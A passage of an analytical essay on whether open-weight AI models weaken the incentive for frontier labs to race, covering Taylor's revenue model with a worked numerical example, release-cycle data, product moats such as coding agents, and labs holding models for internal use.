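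Until this autumn, lower prices increased use enough to raise total spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, customers used 39% more tokens but spent about the same. If the rest of the market follows, further price cuts will no longer pay for themselves.

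### The dispute over racing

Bostrom worried in 2016 that openness would narrow the gap between rivals and tempt the leader to skip safety work. Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2024) argued in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* that open models probably weaken the incentive to race by making racing less profitable.

In Taylor's simplified theory, f(x) is what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train. One company sells a closed model that cost y, while the best open model cost a smaller amount, x. Customers can use the open model for nothing, so they will pay only for the difference. With n customers over m days,

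revenue = n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

and a better open model reduces it. The effect on the next model is less obvious. If the open model stays behind the company's current one, an upgrade earns the same extra revenue however good the open model is. If the open model is about to pass the current one, the upgrade earns less.

Suppose one customer values the current closed model at $10 a day and the best open model at $6. The company selling the closed model can charge the difference, $4 a day. Over 100 days, an upgrade worth $14 a day raises its revenue from $400 to $800. Now suppose that after 50 days someone releases an open model worth $12 a day. The company then earns $400 in the first 50 days and $100 in the next 50 if it has the upgrade, compared with $200 and nothing if it doesn't.

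| Value of the upgraded model | Extra revenue if the open model stays at $6 | Extra revenue if it reaches $12 after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| $11 a day | $100 | $50 |
| $14 a day | $400 | $300 |

The open release makes both upgrades less profitable, as Taylor predicts, but it cuts the return on the small upgrade by half and on the large one by only a quarter. A company that still intends to compete therefore has more reason to favor the large one.

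Spending since 2024 doesn't suggest that the race is weakening. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on GPUs in 2024, according to the American government agency NTIA. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's commitments cover future years and much of the capacity will serve customers. Taylor's claim could still be right, because spending might have been even higher without open models.

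The theory's assumptions are a bigger problem. It assumes a single closed company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each lose customers if the other moves ahead. It also leaves out how much an open release helps others train their own models, as Taylor acknowledges. Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab trained large models in 2026 and gave them away because they expected to earn money from other services. A government that wants AI for military strength has little reason to care that the price of tokens has fallen. An open release may even encourage such a government by making the leaders look easier to catch.

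The record fits Bostrom's worry better, but only partly. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first era of language models, every 120 days in the second, and every 51 days in the current era of agents. By their dates, Anthropic held the model behind Fable 5 before release for about half as long as OpenAI had held GPT-4, which faced no close rival. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, and a shorter wait might reflect faster testing. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems, which one wouldn't expect from a company under pressure, given Bostrom's argument. The pressure on each company's release dates comes at least as much from the other as from open models.

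### Faster releases and finished products

Nicolas calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have a median release cycle of eight weeks, about half the time that open models need to catch up. By the time an open model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer has usually released two more. Customers who insist on the best model therefore keep paying a premium for each new release. They will do so only while each new model is noticeably better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol disappointed users in September, according to Woolf, and OpenAI replaced it within a week.

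The leaders also sell software that is harder to copy than a model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines a model with a program that lets it read files, run commands and check its own work. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 but was no better to use, which Cloutier and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's cruder equivalent of Claude Code. They report that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after Claude Code's general release in May 2025, though much of that growth also coincided with better models.

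Patience describes a Google agent that chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job according to quality and cost, so the product is not tied to Google's own model. A company that controls that choice can keep the customer even if a competitor has a better model. It could also send easy work to an open model and keep the savings, in which case open weights would lower its costs instead of threatening its business.

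### Models the leaders keep to themselves

A developer can also protect its lead by using a model internally before selling it. Rivals can't query the model, so they can't distil it, and the developer can use it to improve its own work. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 to make itself run more efficiently. OpenAI also sold that model, but it could do the same with one it kept private.

How much lead this restores depends on both sides' delays:

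lead in development = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

If a rival releases a comparable model three months after the leader, the public lag is three months. But if the leader waited four months to release its finished model and the rival waited only one, the leader finished six months earlier.

Waiting also has a downside, which depends on how rivals catch up. If they mostly copy released models, holding one back delays them too, and the developer can still sell it at a premium later. If they reach the same abilities independently, a model held for four months may already have an open-weight equivalent on the day it goes on sale. Fable 5 still set a new high when Anthropic released it in June, so rivals had not matched it by then.

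A model held back from release can restore a technical lead that public comparisons can't measure, but it earns no revenue from customers and doesn't support the price of the models on sale. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that universities can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems, let alone test them before release. The evaluators now inside Anthropic could record when each internal model reached a given ability. If they published those dates, outsiders could measure the delay from when the leader's internal model reached that ability.
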